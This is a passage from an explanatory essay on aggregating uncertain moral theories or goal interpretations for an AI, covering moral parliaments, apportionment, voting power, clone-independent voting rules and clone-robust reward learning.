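In the online post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) described a different approach, developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote. A small theory's delegates can give up their influence on most issues to get their way on the few most important to their theory. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might donate some income to reduce the risk of human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

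If the delegates knew that the most popular option always wins, a bloc with 51% of the votes could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore imagines that the delegates believe the winner is drawn by lottery, so that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority can then gain from compromising with a small minority. The parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes, so an unpopular option never wins by chance.

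In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and so favours pork pie, the meal she would enjoy most. She has 30% in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on eating pork. My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie. My Favourite Option picks linguine with clams, which is permissible under theories with a combined credence of 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which few delegates would put first but none would strongly oppose. If Kira divided her 40% between two versions of the human-centred theory, My Favourite Theory would switch to the linguine, but the parliament would still have 40 delegates arguing for the pie.

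Newberry and Ord conclude that their approach doesn't depend on how one divides up theories. It makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten varieties of it have 9 each, as long as all ten agree on the choice at hand. That condition matters because a large family whose members differ only slightly can lose under the pretended lottery.

Suppose R2 has 60 of the 100 delegates, 30 for each of two versions. One version scores a studio for format A at 100 and a studio for format B at 90, and the other version reverses these scores. R1's 40 delegates want a clinic, which both versions of R2 score at 0, and there is no compromise plan. The delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes will choose the plan. If everyone votes for their favourite, all of R2's delegates expect a score of 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 57. If all 60 agree on format A, those who prefer A expect 60 and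 the others expect 54. One side gains exactly what the other loses, and tossing a coin for the format brings both back to 57, so neither has a reason to propose a deal. The votes stay at 30, 30 and 40. The parliament then opens the clinic because it has the most votes, although 60 delegates think either studio would be far better.

Voting on two plans at a time would avoid this, since either studio beats the clinic 60 to 40. But Newberry and Ord show that such votes can produce a cycle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Asking delegates to approve every plan they find acceptable would also let the two versions combine their votes.

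People have begun to build such parliaments. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* represents worldviews as delegates who allocate money to charitable projects, and lets users set the credences and choose among several procedures. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose a parliament with AI models as delegates for deontology (an ethics of rules and duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Anyone who builds a parliament like these has to decide whether to count utilitarianism as one view or several.

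### Rounding credences to whole delegates

A parliament with one delegate for each percentage point can represent credences of 52% and 48% exactly. If each delegate is a separate AI model, a programmer may be able to run only five, and would then need a rule for rounding. One such rule is the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate seats to parties. It divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and awards the seats to the largest results.

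Suppose R2 has 52 and R1 has 48. The five largest results are 52, 48, 26, 24 and 17.3, so R2 gets three delegates and R1 gets two. If the programmer splits R2 into two versions with 26 each, the five largest results are 48, 26, 26, 24 and 16, so R1 gets three delegates and each version of R2 gets one. R1 has gained a majority even though its credence is unchanged and both versions of R2 may favour the same plan.

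Under D'Hondt, splitting can lose seats for a family but never gain any. Under the largest-remainder method, it can do either. This method gives each party the whole number of seats in its exact share, then hands out the leftover seats in order of the largest fractions. It gives the same results as D'Hondt for the 52 and 26 + 26 cases. But if R2 stays whole and R1 splits its 48 into 34 and 14, the exact shares of five seats are 2.6 for R2 and 1.7 and 0.7 for the versions of R1. The two leftover seats go to the versions of R1, which then have three delegates between them instead of two.

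The effect is extreme when there are many small versions. If R1 has a credence of 0.5 and the other 0.5 is split equally among the 1,023 selections of video formats, the D'Hondt method gives R1 every seat in a parliament of up to 1,022 seats. The parliament needs 2,046 seats before every selection has a delegate and the two sides are equal.

Newberry and Ord suggest that a parliament can be made large enough to represent any credences that are ratios of whole numbers. In a computer program, it is easier to give each reading one delegate whose vote has a weight equal to the reading's credence. This avoids rounding, but splitting a reading can still change which delegates have power.

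### Weight is not the same as power

Suppose R2 has a weight of 40, R1 has 35, and a third reading, R3 (make people give favourable answers on a questionnaire), has 25. A plan passes if readings with more than half the total weight support it. Any two readings can pass a plan together and none can do so alone, so R3 has as much voting power as R2.

The Banzhaf index measures a party's voting power by counting the winning coalitions in which it is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose without it. Here each reading is critical in the two pairs it belongs to but not in the coalition of all three, so each has two of the six critical positions, or a third of the power.

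If R2 becomes two versions with 20 each that vote independently, there are 12 critical positions in total. R1 has six of them, and R3 and each version of R2 have two. R1's share of the power rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while R3's falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The two versions of R2 together still have 1/3. Splitting R2 therefore moves power from R3 to R1, although neither of their weights has changed. This happens because the two versions of R2 cancel out when they disagree, and R1's 35 then beats R3's 25.

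The index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each party voted by tossing its own coin, which is a poor assumption for near-duplicates. If the two versions instead agree on a fraction q of all votes, and R1 and R3 vote at random, R1 decides the result with probability 1 − q/2 and R3 with probability q/2. These probabilities are 75% and 25% when the versions are independent (q = ½), and 55% and 45% when they agree 90% of the time. For exact copies, both are 50%, as they were before the split. A programmer who computed the index from the weights alone would see a large shift in power even if the two versions never disagreed.

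These effects come from the threshold of one half. In Bostrom's pretended lottery, the delegates ignore the threshold in their calculations, but the final count still uses it. A real lottery, such as the random dictator, would remove it from both. But Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that if an agent draws lots at every step, even a theory with very little credence is likely to be acted on eventually. Suppose that a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet forever, while the others consider this terrible. After 1,000 draws, the chance that the agent has shut it down is about 63%.

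### Theories that vote inside a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman built two voting systems for agents that learn by trial and error. Each moral theory scores every action, and the designer sets a credence for each theory in advance. In the first system, Nash voting (named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution), every theory starts each episode with the same budget of votes. At each step, a neural network for each theory decides how many votes to cast for or against each action. The system multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, takes the action with the highest total, and reduces each theory's budget according to the votes it cast. Each network learns to maximise its own theory's score, so it learns to vote tactically.

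In the second system, variance voting, theories can't vote tactically. The agent learns the expected total score under each theory after each action, given what the agent will actually do later. It subtracts the theory's average over the available actions, divides by a standard deviation, and adds up the results, weighted by credence. The variance behind that standard deviation is averaged over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory still has more influence in situations where its scores differ more between actions.

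The test cases were small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people, with X between 1 and 10, unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is hurt, while deontology counts only those whom the agent itself harms. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether X was 2 or 10, because both theories spent their whole budgets. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, the theories sometimes saved votes for later, and X then affected the outcome. Under variance voting, X affected the outcome even in a single problem.

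In a second world, the agent could push a large man onto the tracks (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), do nothing (−X and 0), or compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1). Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose the compromise. Variance voting chose it when the credences in the two theories were fairly close, and more often as X grew.

Variance voting had a different weakness, because adding an option the agent never chose could change its other decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman added an option to the first world that both theories considered disastrous, with scores of −300 and −10. The agent never chose it, but in many cases it now did nothing where it had previously diverted the trolley. The new option had increased utilitarianism's standard deviation more than deontology's, which shrank utilitarianism's votes on everything else. Nash voting was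 unaffected. Each variant was trained only once, and some of the Nash voting runs never stabilised, so these results show the systems' general behaviour better than the exact boundaries.

Ecoffet and Lehman considered splitting when they chose how credence should enter Nash voting. Suppose a theory's budget, instead of its votes, is proportional to its credence, and casting v votes costs v². Utilitarianism with 60% can then cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes for diverting the trolley, and deontology with 40% can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 against. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, the two together cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, and the agent does nothing. Splitting a theory into n equal copies multiplies its total votes by √n, so a theory with a credence of 1% would need only 100 copies to beat a single rival with 99%.

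Giving every theory the same budget and then multiplying its votes by its credence avoids this, because two theories with credence 0.2 have the same total weight as one with credence 0.4. Ecoffet and Lehman chose that version for this reason, but they note that it protects against splitting only if the new theories keep the old preferences. Scaling the budgets by credence would also be safe if n votes used n units of budget instead of n², because two half-budgets would then provide as many votes as one whole budget.

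Their experiments had only two theories voting at a time, so they don't show what a split would do in practice. With Nash voting, two exact copies of R2 with 0.3 each could fail to use their combined 0.6 against R1's 0.4. If one copy casts no votes, the other can't win alone and loses nothing by abstaining too, so both abstaining is also an equilibrium, though not one that two sensible voters would choose.

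The two versions of R2 that prefer different studios should do better here than in Bostrom's parliament. If each backed its own studio, the clinic would win, and either version could improve the outcome by switching to the other's studio. Theories that know how the votes are counted therefore have a reason to coordinate, which the pretended lottery in Bostrom's parliament removes. It is uncertain whether networks would learn to coordinate, given how unstable training was with two networks.

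Under variance voting, exact copies that split one credence between them change nothing, but each version with different scores is normalised by its own standard deviation, which is how R2B gained influence in the earlier example. Following a suggestion of MacAskill's, Ecoffet and Lehman would first add up all theories that share a unit and let them vote as one. R2A and R2B both count videos, so this would put them on one scale and stop the normalisation from magnifying R2B. The designer would still have to judge which readings share a unit, and R1 and R2 plainly don't, since R1 counts people and R2 counts videos.

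## Do clone-independence conditions from voting theory solve the problem?

In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones, a condition to stop similar candidates from changing the result of an election. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, report that Tideman once won a grade-school election after nominating an opponent's best friend. The condition seems to suit a list that contains R2 (make videos of happy humans) twice, although Tideman's clones are candidates and the last section treated the readings as voters.

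### What the condition requires

A clone set is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks a candidate outside the group between two members or tied with one. Whether two readings are clones depends only on the ballots, not on how similar their wording is. For example, two readings that differ by a comma are not clones if one voter ranks a third reading between them.

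Let σ stand for all the ballots, f(σ) for the winner or tied winners under a voting rule f, and σ∖a for the same ballots with candidate a crossed out. The rule is independent of clones if, for every clone set K and every member a of K:

- K contains a winner in f(σ) if and only if the rest of K contains a winner in f(σ∖a).
- A candidate b outside K is in f(σ) if and only if b is in f(σ∖a).

Crossing out a clone may therefore change which clone wins, but not whether a clone wins, nor which outsider wins if none does.

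### Rules that fail and rules that pass

Suppose 100 people oversee the AI and vote on what its goal means. R1 (make humans happy) gets 62 votes and R2 gets 38. A programmer then splits R1 into "make humans feel content" and "make humans smile". The 62 supporters of R1 rank both versions above R2, and the other 38 rank both below it, so the versions are clones. Under plurality, the interpretation with the most first-place votes wins. If 28 people put contentment first and 34 put smiling first, R2 wins with 38, although 62 overseers rank it last.

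Something similar happened in Oregon in 1934. Peter Zimmerman lost the Republican primary for governor to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Zimmerman got 95,519 votes and Dunne got 86,923, and the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) points out that clones hurt each other under plurality but help each other under the Borda rule. With only R1 and R2 on the ballot, R1 wins with 24 points (62 − 38) against R2's −24. Suppose the ballot also includes a poor copy of R2, such as "make blurry videos of happy humans", which all 100 overseers rank just below R2. R1 gets 2 points from each of its 62 supporters and loses 2 for each of the other 38, for a total of 48. R2 gets 2 points from each of its 38 supporters and 0 from each of the other 62, for a total of 76. R2 now wins because even its opponents rank it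 above the blurry copy.

Instant runoff passes Tideman's test. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers that candidate's ballots to the next remaining choice on each. In the first example, it eliminates contentment, which has 28 votes, and transfers them all to smiling, which then beats R2 by 62 to 38. When a clone is eliminated, its ballots always move to another clone if any are left. The last surviving clone therefore has the same votes that a single candidate would have had.

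The Simpson–Kramer method, which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, fails less obviously. Suppose 54 of 99 overseers prefer R1 to R2, and the programmer splits R1 into versions X, Y and Z. A third of the overseers rank them X, Y, Z; a third rank them Y, Z, X; and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Each version then loses to another by 66 to 33. R2 loses to all three, but only by 54 to 45, so R2 wins.

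Schulze (2018) proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that a slight change to this method makes it independent of clones. Schulze's version compares chains of victories instead of single defeats, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. One candidate beats another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than any chain back. In the example, R2 beats nobody head-to-head, so no chain starts from it and one of the versions of R1 wins.

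Ranked Pairs, which Tideman designed to meet the condition, also uses one-on-one results. It accepts them one at a time, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any result that would complete a cycle. The winner is the candidate with no losses among the accepted results. An example from Berker and colleagues' 2025 paper shows how it treats clones. Here, 12 overseers rank the two versions of R1, R2 and R3 (make people give favourable answers on a questionnaire).

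| Overseers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | Contentment, smiling, R2, R3 |
| 2 | Smiling, contentment, R2, R3 |
| 4 | R2, R3, smiling, contentment |
| 3 | R3, smiling, contentment, R2 |

Plurality elects R2 with 4 first places, although contentment would win with 5 if smiling were not on the ballot. Ranked Pairs first accepts R2's win over R3 and smiling's win over contentment, both by 9 to 3. It then accepts the 8-to-4 wins of both versions of R1 over R2. It skips R3's 7-to-5 wins over the two versions because each would complete a cycle. Smiling wins, and if smiling is removed, contentment wins.

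Clones can't disrupt this procedure because they all have the same result against any given outsider. Adding a clone repeats existing victories and defeats but doesn't give any outsider a new way to beat another outsider. Ties need extra care. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, notes that the original version of Ranked Pairs failed the condition and that Zavist and Tideman repaired it in 1989.

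Instant runoff also elects a version of R1 here, but it chooses contentment even though nine of the 12 overseers prefer smiling. Smiling has the fewest first-place votes, so it is eliminated first. Independence of clones permits this result. A stricter condition, composition consistency, also requires the rule to choose the clone that would win if the clones were the only options.

### Are the readings candidates or voters?

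Independence of clones helps whenever something other than the readings themselves ranks them. These voters could be overseers, as above, or meta-preferences, such as "when a thing differs from a recording of it, the thing is what matters". They could also be pieces of evidence, such as interviews with the designers, each of which ranks the readings by how well they fit what the designers said. In each case, a clone-independent rule lets a programmer list R2 in ten wordings without changing R1's chances, provided that every voter ranks the ten next to each other. The condition doesn't protect against duplicate voters, such as an interview report that one interviewer copied from another.

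The condition also helps when the readings vote and the AI's planning program produces near-copies of a plan. Suppose R1 has a credence of 0.6 and ranks three plans in the order clinic, festival, studio, while R2 has a credence of 0.4 and ranks them in the opposite order. With votes weighted by credence, the Borda rule gives the clinic 0.4 points, the festival 0 and the studio −0.4. The program then adds a studio with a leaking roof and another with a leaking roof and bad lighting. Both readings rank the three studios next to each other, with the original first. The original studio now scores 1.6, the clinic 0.8 and the festival 0.4, so adding two worse studios has changed the AI's choice from the clinic to the original studio.

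This counts against MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's preference for Borda when theories only rank options, at least for an AI that writes its own list of plans. The alternatives have flaws too. Suppose R1 and R2 have 40% of the votes each, and the other 20% belong to a reading that ranks the festival first. The festival beats both the studio and the clinic by 60 to 40, but instant runoff eliminates it first. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method elect any plan that beats each of the others, so they choose the festival. But they have the same defect as the commander's vote in the last section, where a theory's extra votes could replace the winner with a plan that the theory ranked lower.

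None of these rules helps when the copies are among the voters. Listing R2 twice still breaks the tie between the clinic and the studio under instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, just as it does under plurality. Tideman's condition compares elections with the same voters and different candidates, so it doesn't apply.

Voting theorists usually want a second identical voter to count. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, assume a form of continuity based on the idea that an overwhelmingly large group should decide the outcome. They also assume homogeneity, which means that copying the whole electorate doesn't change the outcome. This protects against duplicates only when every reading gets the same number of copies, so doubling R2 alone still breaks its tie with R1.

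The distinction is easy to miss in work on AI. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that independence of clones is important for choosing a chatbot's responses, because two candidate responses may often be very similar. Its example is a restaurant that loses a vote once someone lists its two floors as separate options.

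Their warning applies to the usual way of training a chatbot on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the standard method ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. Adding near-copies of a response can therefore change the ranking. Researchers have begun to design reward-learning methods that resist this effect.

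In both papers, the near-copies are responses and the voters are people. But Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting ethical principles vote on an AI's responses, which is much like letting readings vote on plans. If the principles include both "be honest" and "never deceive", those two still get separate votes under a clone-independent rule.

### What would make a rule ignore a second identical vote?

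The closest condition for voters comes from research on online polls, where one person can vote under several names. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes. It satisfies participation if nobody ever gains by not voting.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves that if a rule meets both conditions, adding a copy of a voter never changes the result. Its version of false-name-proofness covers only repeats of a voter's own ranking. Suppose a copy of R2 changed the winning plan from P to Q. False-name-proofness rules out R2 preferring Q to P, since R2 would then gain from the copy. Participation rules out the copy preferring P to Q, since the copy would then do better by not voting. R2 and its copy have the same strict ranking, so P and Q must be the same plan.

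A list with duplicate readings needs this protection, but few rules provide it. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that no rule without randomness can meet both conditions and also treat all candidates alike. One obstacle is that when two voters want opposite things, a rule that favours neither voter and neither candidate can't choose. A coin toss would break the tie, but a stronger result also covers rules that use chance.

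*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) allows randomness and requires that no voter gain from casting extra votes, even votes for different rankings. All rules that treat candidates alike and meet both conditions have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule picks a candidate at random. Otherwise it draws two candidates at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that candidate wins, and if not, the rule tosses a coin between them.

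A rule of this form would choose the studio, the festival and the clinic with probability ⅓ each, because R1 and R2 disagree about every pair. If both readings rank a fourth option, doing nothing, last, the best rule of this form never chooses it but still picks among the other three plans at random. Adding a thousand copies of R2 changes none of these probabilities, and neither would adding a thousand good reasons to think R2 is right, if each one enters as a vote.

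With two candidates, the best such rule is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a coin. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that this rule would decide a 100-to-1 vote by coin toss. They find a much better rule for when each extra vote costs the voter c, where getting one's preferred outcome is worth 1. If both candidates have votes, the leader wins with probability ½ + c × (the lead), up to a maximum of 1. As the number of voters grows, the chance that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1.

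Their solution doesn't work for readings. It makes extra votes not worth buying, but a program can list a reading twice by accident, without anyone paying for the copy. If c is 0.15 and R1 and R2 have one vote each, an accidental copy of R2 raises the studio's chance against the clinic from 50% to 65%. Removing the motive for making copies is therefore not enough, and a rule for readings has to give the same result with or without the copy.

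Deleting repeated rankings before the vote would do that for exact copies. Bonifacio and Fioravanti point out that any rule that depends only on which rankings are cast, not on how often each occurs, is false-name-proof in their weaker sense. But with only two plans, only two rankings are possible, so a hundred different readings that favour the clinic count no more than one that favours the studio. With more plans, near-copies survive the deletion if their rankings differ. Versions of R2 that disagree about three nearly identical studios can rank them in six different orders, which gives R2 six votes against one for an undivided R1.

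Designers don't have to accept such poor rules, because they know more than the organiser of an online poll. They can compare two readings before the vote and give R2 and its copy half a vote each. This violates anonymity, the principle that every ballot counts the same, which any false-name-proof rule that satisfies participation must obey. Conitzer and colleagues question whether AI developers need anonymity, partly because some evaluators may have influenced others and so may not count as independent. The impossibility results show what happens if a designer chooses not to use such information and relies on the voting rule to detect copies from the ballots alone.

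### A lottery that ignores cloned plans

The strongest theorem about clones and randomness comes from Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. It combines two conditions:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, the two groups together would also choose it.
- Composition consistency: clones don't change any outsider's probability, and they divide their own probability as they would in an election among themselves.

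No rule without randomness meets both conditions, even if the second requires only that clones not change the other candidates' probabilities of winning. Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method all ignore clones, but under these rules two groups can each elect the same candidate when they vote separately and a different one when they vote together. Exactly one rule with randomness meets both conditions, and it chooses what Brandl and colleagues call a maximal lottery.

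A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive expected margin against it, where the margin in a one-on-one contest is the votes for a candidate minus the votes against it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes this as a game against an adversary who picks the other lottery. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors has the same property, since no other strategy beats it on average.

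Before the split, the same 12 overseers prefer R1 to R2 by a margin of 4, R2 to R3 by 6, and R3 to R1 by 2. The maximal lottery gives R1 a probability of ½, R2 ⅙ and R3 ⅓. Against an interpretation drawn from this lottery, R1 wins by 4 one sixth of the time and loses by 2 one third of the time, so its average margin is zero. R2 and R3 also have average margins of zero. If the programmer splits R1 into contentment and smiling, R2 and R3 keep their probabilities, and smiling gets all of R1's ½ because it beats contentment by 9 to 3.

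An AI can use this result without choosing at random. Brandl and colleagues say the probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time. The lottery also often involves no randomness, since a candidate who beats every other gets probability 1.

All of this concerns cloned candidates. Population-consistency doesn't protect against copied voters, because it covers only groups that already agree on a lottery. Between two candidates, the theorem's conditions force simple majority rule, which gives a copied voter as much power as possible. If R1 and R2 have one vote each on the studio, the festival and the clinic, every margin is zero and every lottery is maximal. Adding a second copy of R2 makes the studio certain to win. Under the random dictator rule, which draws one voter and follows its first choice, the same copy raises the studio's chance only from ½ to ⅔. This rule also leaves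 the other candidates' probabilities unchanged when a candidate is cloned, though it fails composition consistency.

Brandl and colleagues trace the clone condition back to a principle that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz called "deletion of repetitious states". Arrow and Hurwicz were studying choice under ignorance, where a person doesn't know which state of the world is true. Two states are repetitious if every action has the same result in both. Such a state resembles a duplicated reading more than a duplicated plan, so the older principle fits the problem better than the clone condition from voting theory does. Maximin satisfies the older principle, and exact duplicates didn't change its result in the bargain.

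### When a few voters separate the copies

Even where Tideman's condition applies, a single voter can prevent two readings from being clones. If one overseer cares about file formats and ranks R1 between the two format versions of R2, the theorems about clones no longer cover them. Delemazure therefore measures how close two candidates are to being clones, in two ways:

- α is the share of voters who don't rank the two candidates next to each other.
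- β is the average number of other candidates that voters place between them.

α and β are both zero for exact clones, and they are equal when there are only three candidates. With more candidates they can differ greatly. In one of Delemazure's examples, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine of them rank one pair of candidates side by side, but the tenth puts one of the pair at the top and the other at the bottom, so α is 0.1 while β is 9.8. For another pair in the same election, both are 0.4, because four voters place a single candidate between the two.

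A natural demand is that removing either of two near-clones shouldn't change the result, except that if one of them was winning, the other should take its place. Delemazure proves that no rule can meet this demand for any α above zero if it follows the majority when only two candidates remain. The proof needs just three candidates. Suppose that 1,001 voters cast these ballots:

- 500 voters: A, B, C
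- 500 voters: C, B, A
- 1 voter: A, C, B

Everyone ranks B and C next to each other, so they are exact clones. Only one voter ranks C between A and B, so A and B are near-clones with an α of about 0.001. The rule breaks the demand whichever candidate wins. If A wins, removing A should make B win, but C beats B by 501 to 500. If B wins, removing B should make C win, but A beats C by 501 to 500. If C wins, removing C should make B win, but A beats B by the same margin.

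The result is less serious than it sounds, because almost all the voters rank A and C at opposite ends. B counts as a near-copy of both only because it is usually in the middle, and with three candidates, being next to each other on a ballot is weak evidence of similarity. A, B and C form a short chain of near-duplicates, like the one that joined R1 to R2 earlier, and no rule should have to treat the two ends of such a chain as interchangeable.

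Delemazure also tests a weaker demand, that it should be possible to remove at least one of the two near-clones without changing whether the pair wins or which outsider does. From four candidates on, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method all fail even this, however small α is. Here is Delemazure's example for instant runoff with 405 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, C, D |
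| 100 | B, A, C, D |
| 100 | D, A, B, C |
| 101 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |

Only the last four voters, about 1% of the total, separate A from B. With all four candidates on the ballot, D has the fewest first places and goes out. D's votes pass to A, C goes out next, and A wins. If either A or B is removed, the other starts with 202 votes, D with 102 and C with 101. C goes out first, its votes pass to D, and D wins by 203 to 202. So if A and B are two versions of R2, one of them wins when both are on the list, but either would lose without the other, because the near-copy changes who goes out first.

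The weaker demand is easier to meet with three candidates and a single winner. Instant runoff meets it whenever α is at most ⅓, and Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method meet it for every α. Instant runoff can fail only if the outsider is eliminated first, in which case the outsider has at most a third of the first-place votes. At most another third of the voters separate the near-clones, so at least one near-clone will always beat the outsider head-to-head.

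Delemazure extends the positive result for Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method to larger elections with an odd number of voters. Both methods meet the weaker demand if the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it in one-on-one votes, has at most three members. Large elections usually have a candidate who beats all the others, so the Smith set has one member. When there is no such candidate, the set rarely has more than three.

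### Near-clones in real ballots

Delemazure examined three sets of real votes to see how often these failures occur. The first is from 1,070 local elections in Scotland, where parties often put up several candidates. The second is from 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges each. The third is from 2,581 small deliberations, in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions.

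None of the Scottish elections had exact clones, even among candidates of the same party. The α of the closest pair in each election averaged 0.24, and almost all pairs with an α of 0.2 or less belonged to the same party. Exact clones appeared in 46% of the skating competitions and 36.5% of the deliberations. If five people ranked four statements at random, exact clones would appear only about 17% of the time.

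For each pair with an α above 0 and up to 0.2, Delemazure checked whether the rule met the stronger demand. The table shows the share of pairs for which it did.

| Rule | Scottish elections | Figure skating | Deliberations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 94% | 100% | 85% |
| Ranked Pairs | 94% | 100% | 83% |
| Borda | 84% | 100% | 71% |
| Plurality | 84% | 100% | 73% |

The two rules that handle exact clones perfectly also do better with near-clones, though the theorems don't guarantee this. The closer two candidates are to being clones, the more often these rules meet the stronger demand. The skating results are little help in choosing a rule, because there is usually a clear winner and removing another skater rarely changes who wins.

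All four rules met the weaker demand for at least 90% of all pairs, however different the candidates were, so meeting it means little. In the deliberations, instant runoff failed it for 5% of the pairs with an α of 0.4 but only 3% of the pairs that no voter ranked together. In those 'never together' pairs, one statement was often near the bottom of every ballot, and removing it made no difference.

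The deliberations are probably the best guide to a vote on readings, because a designer might have only a handful of overseers or meta-preferences as voters, and a program would write the candidates from shared material. With five voters, an α of 0.2 means that a single voter separates the pair. That was enough to make instant runoff fail the stronger requirement for 15% of the near-clone pairs, about half Borda's failure rate.

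Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule without randomness can handle near-clones among four or more candidates, and suggests looking for a randomized rule under which removing a near-clone changes the probabilities only slightly. Maximal lotteries don't meet this condition. With the 1,001 ballots above, they choose A with certainty, but if A is removed, they choose C with certainty rather than A's near-copy B.

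The random dictator does qualify. If a candidate is removed, the voters who ranked it first switch to their next choice, which is its near-clone unless they are among the share α who separate the two. The outsiders' combined chance of winning therefore rises by at most α. In the election with 405 voters, removing B raises D's chance from 24.7% to 25.2%, whereas under instant runoff the same removal changes D from a certain loser to a certain winner.

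## Can similar readings be made to share their weight?

A designer who knows roughly how far apart the readings are can use those distances to set their weights before any vote or bargain. Two exact copies of R2 (make videos of happy humans) would then split one full share, two unrelated readings would get a full share each, and two near-copies would get a total between one and two shares.

### Near-copies in reward learning

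Near-copies also cause trouble for developers who train a chatbot on human feedback, because the standard method ranks the chatbot's answers by their Borda scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C; 30% rank them C, A, B; and 30% rank them B, C, A. Everyone values their first choice at 100, their second at 10 and their third at 1. When someone compares two answers, their chance of picking each one is its value divided by the sum of the two values, so people sometimes pick the answer they value less.

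A then beats B in 64% of comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 55%. The table shows the sum of each answer's win rates, counting ½ for its comparison with itself.

| Answer | Original list | With an exact copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.91 |

B usually beats the copy and A usually loses to it, so adding the copy moves B ahead of A even though nobody's opinion has changed.

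Merging exact copies would prevent this, but a language model rarely writes the same answer twice and is more likely to replace an adjective with a synonym. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones, which the standard method lacks. For any tolerance, however small, there must be some distance such that adding a new answer within that distance of an old one changes no old answer's reward by more than the tolerance. The rewards of the new answer and its neighbour must also differ by no more than the tolerance.

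### Weighting an answer by the space around it

To correct for this, Procaccia and colleagues treat answers as points in a space and weight each one by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer on the list. The training method then multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both answers. They illustrate the weights by placing three answers at corners of a square with sides of length 1, then adding a near-copy of the third answer.

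| Position of the answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | not on the list | 0.395 |

Almost all of the near-copy's weight comes from its neighbour. The two have a combined weight of 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the excess shrinks to zero as they move closer together. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided people's opinions of an answer change only gradually as its position changes.

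They tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and also played three types of visitor whose tastes followed the pattern of the three groups above. From 1,000 comparisons, the standard method learned to give romance the highest average reward. The team then repeated the experiment with a fourth topic, restaurants, whose descriptions were near-copies of those about food. The standard method now rated art highest, while the average rewards under the weighted method stayed roughly the same.

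The visitors' tastes form a cycle, the situation in which copies of one answer help a second answer against a third. The experiment shows that near-copies can change what a system learns, but Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

A guarantee about rewards doesn't guarantee behaviour either, because the next stage of training can magnify small differences, as Halpern and colleagues point out. In the usual formula, a reward gap of g multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(βg), where β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If β is 100, a gap of only 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 148. An AI that always takes the plan with the highest weighted score could also switch plans after a tiny change in the weights, but this is less worrying because it happens only when the two plans have almost the same score.

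### From candidates to voters

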